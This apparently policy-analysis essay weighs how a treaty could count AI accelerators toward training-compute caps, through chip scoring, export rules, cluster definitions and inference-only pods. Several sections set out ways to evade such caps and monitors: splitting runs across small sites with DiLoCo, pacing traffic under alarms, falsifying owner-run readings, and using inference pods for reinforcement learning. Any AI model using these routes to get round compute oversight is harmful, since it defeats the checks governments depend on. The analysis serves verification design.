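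An illustrative composite score is the square root of a chip's TPP relative to the H100 multiplied by its memory bandwidth relative to the H100. Compared with TPP alone, this raises the H20's score from 0.15 to 0.42, which may better reflect its real usefulness. But it lowers the score of Google's Trillium, which has little memory bandwidth, from 0.93 to 0.67. Google used Trillium to train Gemini 2.0, so a training cap that discounts it by almost a third is hard to defend. Chipmakers could also lower their scores further by combining fast arithmetic with slow memory. And nobody can derive the right weights for TPP and bandwidth from physics, so governments would bargain over them.

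Setting a separate limit on each property removes the need for weights. The January 2026 rule takes this approach. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions, all bandwidth between a chip and its memory must count as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a maker cannot exclude it from both by moving memory elsewhere. However, separate limits can only determine whether a chip qualifies for a category, not how much it adds to a cluster's total.

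For a cap on training FLOP, the highest arithmetic score is the best of these options because it is simple, errs toward overcounting, and measures what the cap limits. Separate limits on memory and links would be more useful for deciding which chips to treat differently.

### Who tests a new type

Someone has to check the maker's figures. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter states each chip's TPP, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, link speed and peak power consumption, and explains any changes since launch. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory tests a sample that it chooses itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale beyond its fee. The bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason.

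China is unlikely to accept these terms in a treaty, and letting the exporter choose and pay the laboratory is a weakness even in domestic use. Under a treaty, each side could test the other's chips in its own laboratory. For most types this would be easier than inspecting missiles, because the chips are for sale. Google mostly rents out its TPUs instead of selling them, so it would have to provide samples.

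A test can prove that a chip reaches a certain rate, but not that it will never go faster with different software. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia released a test version of its driver that accidentally removed the limiter. A chip should therefore get a lower number only if the limit on its speed is physical and permanent, for example because the maker has burned out connections inside it.

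START I's 40% rule suggests a way to set the number for a type of accelerator that nobody has examined yet. The H20 reportedly uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic disabled. If every chip had to count for at least 40% of the highest TPP known for a chip with the same area of silicon, the H20 would start at about 6,300 TPP instead of 2,368. Nvidia could then get the lower number by showing inspectors that the disabled parts cannot be re-enabled.

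Governments will sometimes disagree about a chip's number, and a rival has a motive to exaggerate the chip's speed. One solution is to require a party that thinks a chip is faster than its entry to supply a program that reaches the higher rate, which both laboratories would then run. If they confirm the rate, the number would go up. This would settle arguments about speed, but not about how to weigh a new number format, which is a political choice.

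### When software should raise a number

Most software improvements should not change the number. Better algorithms do not make the chip faster, so they are a reason to lower the cap instead. A number based on the chip's peak performance already accounts for better code that keeps the chip busy more of the time.

The number should go up when new software raises the peak itself, by removing a limiter, increasing the clock speed or enabling a format that the table had not scored. The increase should apply to every chip that could run the software, because an inspector cannot easily tell who has installed it.

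Raising the number assigned to a chip could suddenly put an owner over the cap, even if they had bought nothing. START I didn't have this problem, since no party could raise a missile's number. Owners would need time to disconnect hardware, perhaps a few months. Scoring chips at the limit of their hardware from the start would make these sudden breaches rarer.

### Export rules that already count in TPP

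US law has used fixed counts like these to limit chip quantities, but only for exports and for access to chips abroad. The most ambitious attempt was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, set out in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's framework. It left 18 close allies and partners largely unrestricted, kept the existing strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and gave every other country an allocation. The conversions to H100s below use simple division.

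| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips one buyer could receive per year under a simplified procedure | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Total for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Total for one approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Most of these convert to round numbers of H100s, which suggests that officials chose a number of chips and converted it to TPP afterward. A country could double its allocation by giving the United States security assurances. Approved companies had to accept strict security measures, and their totals did not count against the country's allocation.

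The company totals were the closest that US law has come to a training cap. The bureau estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the totals about 12 months behind that. It published the figures three years ahead so that companies could plan, and intended to review later allocations every year. But the rule limited only the hardware a company could install, so a company within its total could train any model.

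Two details would need to change in a real cap. Only chips above the strictest export threshold counted, so an H20 counted as zero. Chips that an owner lost, damaged, moved or resold also stopped counting, which is too generous for a training cap because a "lost" chip may be in use elsewhere.

None of the allocations ever took effect. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of a new rule.

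The Bureau of Industry and Security published that new rule on November 19, 2026. It targets Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit works out to 758 H100s, in line with the newsletter ChinaTalk's figure of roughly 760, or about 333 B200s.

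WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the TPP in question is the sum over the chips. It covers the capacity that the restricted companies can use, which may be a small part of the data center. Capacity in separate data centers is added together if they share workloads "as a unified whole". The calculation requires knowing who the customers are, but not measuring what the chips compute. If a data center cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before shipping.

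The rule's one departure from a fixed count is an exemption for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social network. The same chips can count in full or not at all depending on what they run, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the government can check their use. Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst quoted in ChinaTalk, warns that a broad reading of the exemption could make it a huge loophole.

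The rule also requires a license when someone uses remote access to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But it sets no limit on the size of a training run, and by ChinaTalk's reading it does not currently apply to data centers inside the United States. At 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, accelerators totaling 12 million TPP would reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Reaching the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues propose would take about 85 years.

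The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A domestic training cap would go further by restricting what American companies do at home with chips they already own, and export-control law gives the bureau no obvious power to do that.

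## From single accelerators to a cluster's training compute

An accelerator's score measures the speed of one chip. To calculate the total training compute that a cap limits, negotiators have to decide which chips to add together, over what period, and what fraction of their peak rate to assume.

### The formula

The count for a cluster is the product of four numbers:

attributed compute = number of accelerators × peak rate × assumed utilization × time

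Ten thousand H100s have a combined peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full utilization for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they would perform about 7.69 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lower assumed utilization reduces the count proportionally.

| Assumed utilization | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

No operator achieves 100% utilization, so counting at that rate uses up part of an owner's cap on computation that never happened. If the count instead assumes 40%, an operator who reaches 60% does 50% more computation than is counted and could exceed the cap without breaking any rule.

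For large training runs, 40% utilization is a fair guess. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek. That works out to 30% of the chips' peak in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15% of their 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. A treaty that fixes a utilization therefore has to state which peak it is a share of.

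If every chip gets the same assumed utilization, the choice of percentage matters little as long as the cap scales with it. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP counted at 40% permits the same hardware as a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counted at 100%. Only the 100% count is an upper limit on what the hardware can do, since the 40% figure is a guess about how well an average operator does. Counting at 100% and setting the cap accordingly seems better, because nobody then has to revise the percentage whenever engineers get better at keeping chips busy.

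The time term also needs a rule, because a count has to cover some period, while the proposed caps apply to a training run however long it lasts. If the count restarts every January, 10,000 H100s would never exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, but at full speed they would pass it in a little over three years. The period should be at least as long as the longest run anyone would plausibly attempt.

Very long runs are unattractive for now because training methods improve while they are underway. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a developer who waits a year and then trains for eight months reaches the same capability sooner than one who starts a two-year run today. The agreement they propose would also restrict the research behind this progress, and if that worked, long runs would become more attractive.

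### The same formula with measured numbers

Regulators already use this formula with actual utilization in place of an assumed one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute under the AI Act. One method multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak rate and the average utilization, using achieved or expected values for each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

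The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, the total is roughly six operations per parameter (or weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method needs no chip data, but someone has to disclose the size of the model and its dataset.

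Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the 10,000 H100s ran at 40%, their owner could report anything from about 2.4 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the Commission's own examples is partly an attributed count, because it takes 370,000 H100 hours from a model card but assumes 50% utilization. The resulting estimate is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

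Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, apply the formula to cloud computing. They describe audits that would check how much compute a cloud company has supplied to each customer, in case the US government ever limits that amount. The company would collect records of which chips each customer used, its bills, and any utilization or power readings it has. It would then total each customer's compute, check the total against the chip-hours billed, and report twice a year. If it could not measure utilization, it could use a default value.

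They rate these audits as relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness, and acknowledge that most of the checks in their paper rely to some degree on documents from the inspected company. An attributed count makes most of those documents unnecessary because it fixes two of the four terms, utilization and time.

| Term | Evidence for measured use | Evidence for an attributed count |
|---|---|---|
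| Number of accelerators | Inventory, and records of which chips each job used | Inventory |
| Peak rate | Published specifications | Agreed table of types |
| Utilization | Readings from the chips, or power data | None, the rule sets it |
| Time | Start and end of each job, from logs or bills | None, the rule sets the period |

An attributed count still depends on a good inventory. Scher and colleagues propose that each country register its larger clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and update the register at least every 90 days. Beyond this information, an attributed count needs little more than the dates when chips arrived or left.

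Measuring use also requires deciding which computation belongs to a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten has to count the computation used to generate all 100, but can leave out a failed experiment whose data they discarded. An inspector would need to understand the project in detail to tell these cases apart.

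### What counts as one cluster

To use the formula, someone must first decide which accelerators to add together. There are four obvious ways to decide this, and a determined owner can get around each of them.

A cluster defined as the accelerators in one building is the easiest to inspect, but two buildings joined by a fiber cable can train one model, and one building may house the equipment of several unrelated companies. Defining a cluster by a shared network is closer to what matters for training, but nearly every computer is on a shared network if the internet counts. A minimum link speed solves that problem, and inspectors can check it by looking at cables and switches, but the speed that training requires keeps falling. Defining a cluster by common ownership covers distant sites, but shell companies can hide who owns them, and the owner of a cloud data center is usually not the one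 training on it.

Scher and colleagues combine several of these tests. Their agreement covers any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are in the same place, have links between servers that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each are therefore covered if they are in the same building, even with no cable between them. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the rule would not cover ordinary computer owners by accident.

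Combining the tests is sensible because an owner has to escape all of them at once. The third test is the weak one because whether distant chips are working together depends on how they are used, which an inventory cannot establish.

(Anyone checking the arithmetic in the agreement should watch the units. The number 15,824 appears both as the TPP of one H100 and as the rate of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. This is a coincidence of multiplying by 16 bits in one case and 16 chips in the other.)

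The agreement also covers any set with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. For many chips, this second limit is much stricter. The table shows the largest number of each type that an owner could keep together without monitoring, calculated from the makers' specifications.

| Accelerator | Allowed by computing rate | Allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 |
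| Nvidia H200 | 16 | 9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 13 |
| Nvidia B200 | 7 | 7 |
| AMD MI325X | 12 | 5 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 17 | 40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 21 | 10 |

The lower number in each row applies, so the memory limit matters most for the H20. Scher and colleagues added this limit to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over several small sites.

### The dispute over 16 H100s

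Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16. Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s would take two to four years, depending on the precision, which they consider somewhat impractical. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would barely affect hobbyists. A lower limit would also be even harder to enforce. The treaty draft on the website If Anyone Builds It gives the same reasons and describes how clusters get harder to find as they shrink. A data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unclear how easy it would be to find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

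Some critics think the limit is far too low. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and 16 H100s at half utilization would need almost 2,000 years to match that. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to train an equally capable model, so the critics see little danger in allowing 64.

The underlying disagreement is about the cap. Scher and colleagues want to stop runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the critics' figure. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach that in a year, or in six months with 8-bit arithmetic. The size of the permitted cluster depends on the cap and on how many years of training the negotiators consider impractical. If they choose four years, at half utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP permits unmonitored clusters of up to 16,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies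 can probably find. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits only 16, well below what anyone can reliably find, so the stricter cap is also much harder to enforce.

A threshold of 16 H100s may also be too high, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possible revision. If efficiency tripled each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five H100s after one year, and fewer than two after two years, to limit capabilities as much as a threshold of 16 does now. They give this as a reason for restricting research, because the rule would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. The more immediate problem is that several clusters of 16 can work together.

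### One training run on many sites

In ordinary training on many chips, each chip works on its own portion of the data, and the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, this requires sending roughly 20 GB, or 160 gigabits. That takes about six seconds over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection. If a step takes five seconds to compute, chips on the office connection would spend 97% of their time waiting.

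DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. With 500 five-second steps between exchanges, the exchanges take up about 6% of the time over the same office connection. (These timings are illustrative and leave out details such as compression, which would reduce the traffic further.) *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that the sites can also continue computing while they exchange data. With enough steps between exchanges, the chips limit the training speed instead of the link. The paper concludes that sites of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer could together train models above the ban threshold of Scher and colleagues in a relatively short time.

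Splitting a run across sites to stay under a per-cluster limit is cheap when the training cap is low but becomes unwieldy as the cap rises. Four sites of 16 H100s each, with accelerators costing about $2 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at half utilization. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take 4,000 such sites and about $2 billion. However, a high cap would probably come with larger permitted clusters, which would reduce the number of sites needed.

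Developers have done this only on a modest scale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. One of these models, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024), was trained on up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, so each server alone would have been within the limit of 16. It was trained on a trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²² FLOP by the Commission's rule of thumb. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval and about a seventeenth of the level at which they ban training.

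*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear whether training over slow links can keep up with the largest companies, which have the fastest networks. But under a cap as low as 10²⁴, an evader wouldn't need to keep up with them, only to pass a level that DeepSeek exceeded in 2024.

Scher and colleagues would forbid owners to split clusters or rotate chips among sites to escape monitoring. This gives the authorities a violation to punish after they have found the sites, but it does not help them find any. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses further responses:

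- The rule could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which might be enough.
- A lower limit on cluster size would make evasion harder, but inspectors would have to track more and smaller owners.
- Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though competent evaders might disguise them.
- Intelligence agencies could search for hidden training operations directly.

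The memory limit is the most interesting because inspectors can check it from an inventory. In DiLoCo each site has to hold the entire model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A site with 1,280 GB can therefore train a model of at most 80 billion parameters, which rules out V3, with 671 billion. But limiting a model's size does not limit its training compute, because developers can train it on more tokens. An 80-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about two trillion tokens, and a model a quarter of that size does so after about eight trillion. The Commission lists models with fewer than two billion parameters that developers trained on 36 trillion tokens. Cutting the memory limit to a quarter would therefore make the illegal models smaller, and probably weaker, without keeping them under the cap.

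### Totals for owners and countries

A more direct answer is to add up everything an owner has, wherever it is. An owner with 16 H100s at each of four sites then counts as having 64, so splitting them up gains nothing. This works well for a company that links its own data centers. It doesn't help when many owners each contribute a few servers, or when one customer rents from several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the rental case to dividing a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

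A total for each country catches both of these cases within its borders. If a country has few accelerators, its total can rule out a violation without any inspection of networks. About 32,000 H100s running at their peak for a year perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so a country with fewer could not have trained a model above a 10²⁷ cap in a year, even if it used every chip together. Under a 10²⁴ cap, the equivalent number is 32 H100s, and hardly any country with an AI industry has so few.

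Limits on total compute are hard to set for large owners. A company with 100,000 H100s has a yearly count of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at peak, three times the highest proposed cap, even if nearly all of its chips serve customers. Setting the company's limit at the training cap would shut down most of its business, but a higher limit would leave room for an illegal training run.

The best compromise is probably to count all of an owner's sites as one cluster unless the owner can prove to inspectors that the links between them are too slow for joint training. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the network. But with methods like DiLoCo, "too slow" may mean slower than an ordinary office connection, and few businesses could operate under that restriction. The presumption also fails for training runs that cross borders or involve many owners. Those cases require evidence about what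 the chips are doing, however the inventory is counted.

### How owners would respond

A fixed count doesn't rise when chips are used more fully, so owners would try to get more training out of each one. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, raising utilization from 40% to 60% adds as much training compute as 5,000 more H100s, which would cost about $156 million at 2025 prices. Owners already have reasons to spend money on faster networks, more memory and better software, but under a binding cap these improvements would be the only way to grow. A rule that counts chips at their peak performance would keep the gains within the cap, while one that counts them at 40% of peak would let owners exceed it.

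A training cap makes old chips a burden to their owners. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 and, at its rated power, uses about 1.8 times as much electricity for the same count. An owner might otherwise keep a paid-off A100 for years for small jobs, but each one takes up room under the cap that a more efficient chip could use. Owners would therefore get rid of A100s early, and the concern is where the chips would go. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and would generally ban the resale of parts. This is strict, but unlike most other parts of a cap, it gives owners a reason to invite inspectors in.

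A fixed count also penalizes owners for keeping spare chips. Large clusters need spares because some chips are always failing, and 500 spares for a cluster of 10,000 would add 5% to its count, though they would sit idle on most days. An owner could keep fewer and accept more interruptions. Exempting spares would be easier on owners, but it would also let them stockpile uncounted chips that they could plug in within hours. Scher and colleagues' treatment of surplus chips errs on the safe side, and a cap could be set slightly higher to allow for spares.

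Fixed counts have their most awkward effect on companies that serve customers. A chatbot service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them are nearly idle at night. If only the operations performed counted against the company's allowance, it might leave those chips idle. Under a fixed count, the idle hours use up part of the allowance anyway, so training is an obvious use for them.

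## Lower counts for clusters that only run finished models

If every accelerator counts at its peak, a company that only runs finished models for customers gets the same count as one that trains models all year. A lower count for hardware that only does inference could correct this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so governments need a way to check an owner who claims to use them only for inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon.

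A lower count requires a physical difference that inspectors can see and operators cannot quickly undo, as with START I's converted bombers. A restriction on the links between accelerators might qualify, because training needs much faster links than inference. A long distance between sites is not enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could train one model in data centers near 23 power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fiber.

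### Why the links matter

In both training and inference, a large model is spread over a group of accelerators that constantly exchange data with each other. In ordinary training, the groups also exchange corrections to the whole model after every step, whereas in inference each group can answer questions without the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap in bandwidth between training and running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. During training, the corrections to those parameters take up about 1.3 TB, and each group of accelerators has to send and receive them about every ten seconds, which requires roughly 260 GB per second. A group of 72 accelerators answering questions with the finished model needs about 1.4 MB per second.

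They also built a small prototype with four A100s in two servers. Training moved 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while answering text questions took about 10 KB per second. Of the inference tasks they tried, image generation used the most bandwidth, peaking at around 700 KB per second. They concluded that a limit of 1 MB per second would work for this setup.

A harder test used DiLoCo, in which the groups exchange their changes only rarely. With 500 steps between exchanges, training an 8-billion-parameter model moved about 100 GB between the servers instead of more than 10 TB. The monitor still detected the exchanges, which appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. But a developer who knew about the monitor could send the same 100 GB slowly and evenly. Staying under the prototype's other alarm, set at 2 GB per hour, would take about two days, which would slow a small run like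 this one but not prevent it. The monitor also runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the owner could trivially falsify its readings.

### Fixed pods

A pod is a small group of accelerators with fast links inside and restricted links to the outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes two ways to enforce its boundary. In a fixed set, each chip can connect only to the other chips in its pod and stops working if it detects a change. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips that contact it and accepts only a certain number of partners, and a regulator can raise or lower that number.

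A fixed set suits a reduced count better than an adjustable cap does. The adjustable cap is more convenient, but an owner who forged the regulator's authorization could turn a thousand pods back into one cluster by sending a message. The main drawback of a fixed set is maintenance. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could securely replace a broken one. They also leave open how large a pod should be and how slow its outside link should be.

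In either version, a few compromised devices could defeat the restriction. Each pod would train on its own share of the data and combine its corrections internally, so only the average would have to pass through an altered chip. Inspectors who find 99% of the chips intact have therefore not shown that the pods are separate.

### Lucid Computing's traffic limits

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) gives figures for the pod and its link. It comes from Lucid Computing, a company that develops this kind of verification technology. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to break it, and Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, produced the analysis behind the paper's main estimate.

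In Lucid's example, a pod is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators, a version of the B200. The rack has 13.5 TB of memory on the accelerators and about 17 TB of slower memory beside them. This is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate for a current frontier model. The design then adds three restrictions:

- A device at the edge of the pod limits traffic to 1 gigabit per second in each direction, averaged over a minute.
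- A router sends every incoming request to a random pod out of at least 100, and pods cannot contact each other directly.
- The pod does nothing except inference. If the model wants to search the web or run code, another machine does it and returns the result as a new request.

Lucid set the limit by calculating the most traffic that a fully occupied pod could need. A text service needs up to about 6 MB per second, and a service that takes in many images needs up to about 60. The limit is 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, so an honest operator should never notice it.

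The random routing will have a more noticeable effect. Chatbot services normally try to send each new message to the machine that already has the earlier conversation in memory. Under this design, the message almost always goes to a different pod, which has to process the whole conversation again. Suppose an AI agent works through a task in 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The pods would process about 5 million tokens of input instead of 100,000. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research. For companies that mostly sell agents, the extra computation could use up much of what they gain from a lower count.

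### Where the factor of 350 comes from

Lucid estimates that secretly training a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times the current frontier, would take at least 350 times as many accelerators, or 350 times as long, as it would without the restrictions.

The estimate starts from memory. Training such a model takes about 480 TB, which fills 16 pods, so the developer has to cut the model into 16 stages and put one in each pod. Every token then crosses between stages 15 times on the way forward and 15 times on the way back, carrying about 8 KB each time after compression. By Lucid's figures, an unrestricted pod would process 12,000 tokens per second, so its crossings would need:

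12,000 × 30 × 8 KB ≈ 2.9 GB per second

The link allows 125 MB per second. Because the router picks pods at random, only about one delivery in 16 reaches a pod with the right stage. That leaves about 8 MB per second of useful traffic, roughly 1/370 of what is needed.

Several assumptions favor the cheater: nothing breaks down, pods never wait unnecessarily for communication, and the compression works at a scale where nobody has demonstrated it. Lucid's central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000. Even at the minimum, 720,000 accelerators would need about four years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the diverted hardware could otherwise have earned $50 billion to $100 billion.

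Other assumptions are less safe. The last row below applies Lucid's formula to a smaller model, and the rest are Lucid's own figures.

| Situation | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Lucid's minimum | about 350 |
| Stronger compression and an unusually narrow model | about 140 |
| Operator decides which pods share a router | as low as 25 |
| Secret model only twice the current frontier size | about 75 |

An operator could exploit the loophole in the third row immediately by putting all the pods with the same stage behind the same router. To counter this, Lucid proposes that auditors randomly shuffle the pods among the routers. After each shuffle, a cheating operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move each pod's part of the model through the slow link.

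Lucid also seems to have overestimated the speed of a pod. It gives 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 40% utilization, which implies a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷, but 72 B200s have a peak of only about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ in 8-bit arithmetic. The analysis probably used the doubled rate that makers advertise for data that is half zeros. With the lower speed, every number in the table falls by about half, because an unrestricted cluster would take twice as long while the secret run, limited by the links, would take as long as before. But a slower pod needs less traffic to serve its customers, so a limit of half a gigabit per second would bring the slowdown back to 350.

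### Why 7,200 accelerators cannot count as 21

A data center with 100 of these pods has 7,200 accelerators. If the restrictions slow down joint training by a factor of 350, it is tempting to divide:

7,200 / 350 ≈ 21 accelerators

But a single pod has 72 accelerators, and the design doesn't stop it from training a smaller model by itself. At Lucid's figure of 2.88 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one pod reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed caps, in about 40 days. At the corrected speed, it takes about 90. The traffic monitor wouldn't detect this, because the training needs no link outside the pod, and all 100 pods could do this at once. The models could still be large by ordinary standards. DeepSeek's V3 would take up about 11 TB during training at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of one pod's accelerators.

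Each pod therefore needs a minimum count, set by what it can train alone, and that is the full count of its accelerators. Slow links can justify a discount only on what the pods add to each other. For a cap on single training runs, a simple formula would count one pod in full and the others at the reduced rate:

72 + 7,128 / 350 ≈ 92 accelerators

In a data center of this size, the minimum affects the count much more than the estimated slowdown does. If the true slowdown is 175, the count rises only from 92 to 113, but the count for 10,000 pods would rise from about 2,100 to 4,200.

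Whether this helps an owner depends on the cap. One pod running at its 8-bit peak does about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Counted in full, the data center would use up a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under a year, but counted as 92 accelerators it would need almost 80 years. Under the strictest cap, the 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, even one pod would exceed the limit after five weeks. The pods would have to be much smaller, perhaps within the 16 H100-equivalents (seven B200s) that Scher and colleagues allow outside monitored facilities. Pods that small could not run the largest current models, because seven B200s have 1.26 TB of memory and a model with 6 trillion parameters needs 3 TB even at 4 bits per parameter.

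### When the model fits in a pod

The factor of 350 applies only to models that are too large for one pod. If the model fits, every pod can hold a complete copy, and the pods can train together with DiLoCo. Random routing then offers little protection because every pod needs the same update.

For a model the size of V3, an update in 8-bit numbers is 671 GB and takes about 90 minutes to pass through the link. If each pod does 500 steps of five seconds between exchanges, it does about 42 minutes of computing for every 90 minutes of communication. It would therefore run at a little under half speed, assuming it can compute while it sends and receives. With 4-bit numbers, it would run at almost full speed.

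Lucid maintains that its restrictions would still prevent such a run from spreading efficiently over many pods, but it gives no calculation for this case. In practice the slowdown would probably be worse than a factor of two. The developers of Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion parameters by a similar method, but they used only 20 copies and exchanged updates every 30 steps. It is unknown whether 100 copies of a model as large as V3 can learn well with much less communication. Still, an attributed count is meant to be an upper bound, and 92 accelerators is not one if the pods might do the work of 3,600. The design enforces a limit on model size much better than a limit on training compute.

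A lower bandwidth limit would help. A text-only service could run on 100 megabits per second, a tenth of Lucid's limit, and still have twice the bandwidth it needs. At that speed, the same DiLoCo run would be about 20 times slower. It would make sense to discount text-only pods more than pods that handle images, and to give no discount for joint training until somebody has tried hard to train across the pods and failed.

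### Inference that improves models

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer reinforces a model's successful trial answers, blurs the distinction between training and inference. A large part of the computation goes into generating the answers, which is ordinary inference. Pods could do that part continuously, sending out text that looks like answers to customers, while a small cluster elsewhere adjusts the model.

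The pods would need the adjusted model back from time to time. Sending a model with 6 trillion parameters in 8-bit numbers over Lucid's link takes about 13 hours, which is slow but not prohibitive. LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, makes the updates far smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both techniques as gaps in their approach and leave them to future work. Lucid excludes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning inside a single pod from its claims.

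Inspectors could block the return path, but even an honest operator has to load a model onto the pods at the start, which exceeds a strict traffic limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which would first check that the weights belong to a permitted model. If weights could only reach the pods through this server, the pods could not receive a stream of adjusted versions.

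No restriction on links can stop an approved model from writing training data for its successor, since the same paragraph can be an answer to a customer or a training example, depending on who keeps it. The European Commission and Aguirre both count the compute used to generate such data toward the new model's total, but a reduced count would leave most of it out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying only the division of compute between training and inference would not be enough to catch covert AI development. This seems right if the aim is to stop models from improving at all. Verifying the division is still useful for a cap on pre-training, because pre-training still has to move large amounts of data between accelerators. A treaty that grants a lower count should therefore say that it applies only to the pre-training cap, and should count the pods in full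 if their output goes back to the developer.

### Required shares of compute

To apply such a rule, someone has to find out where the output goes. The AI Futures Project would leave this to auditors inside the companies. Under its proposal, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, give a simpler split of 80% for customers and 20% for research and development.

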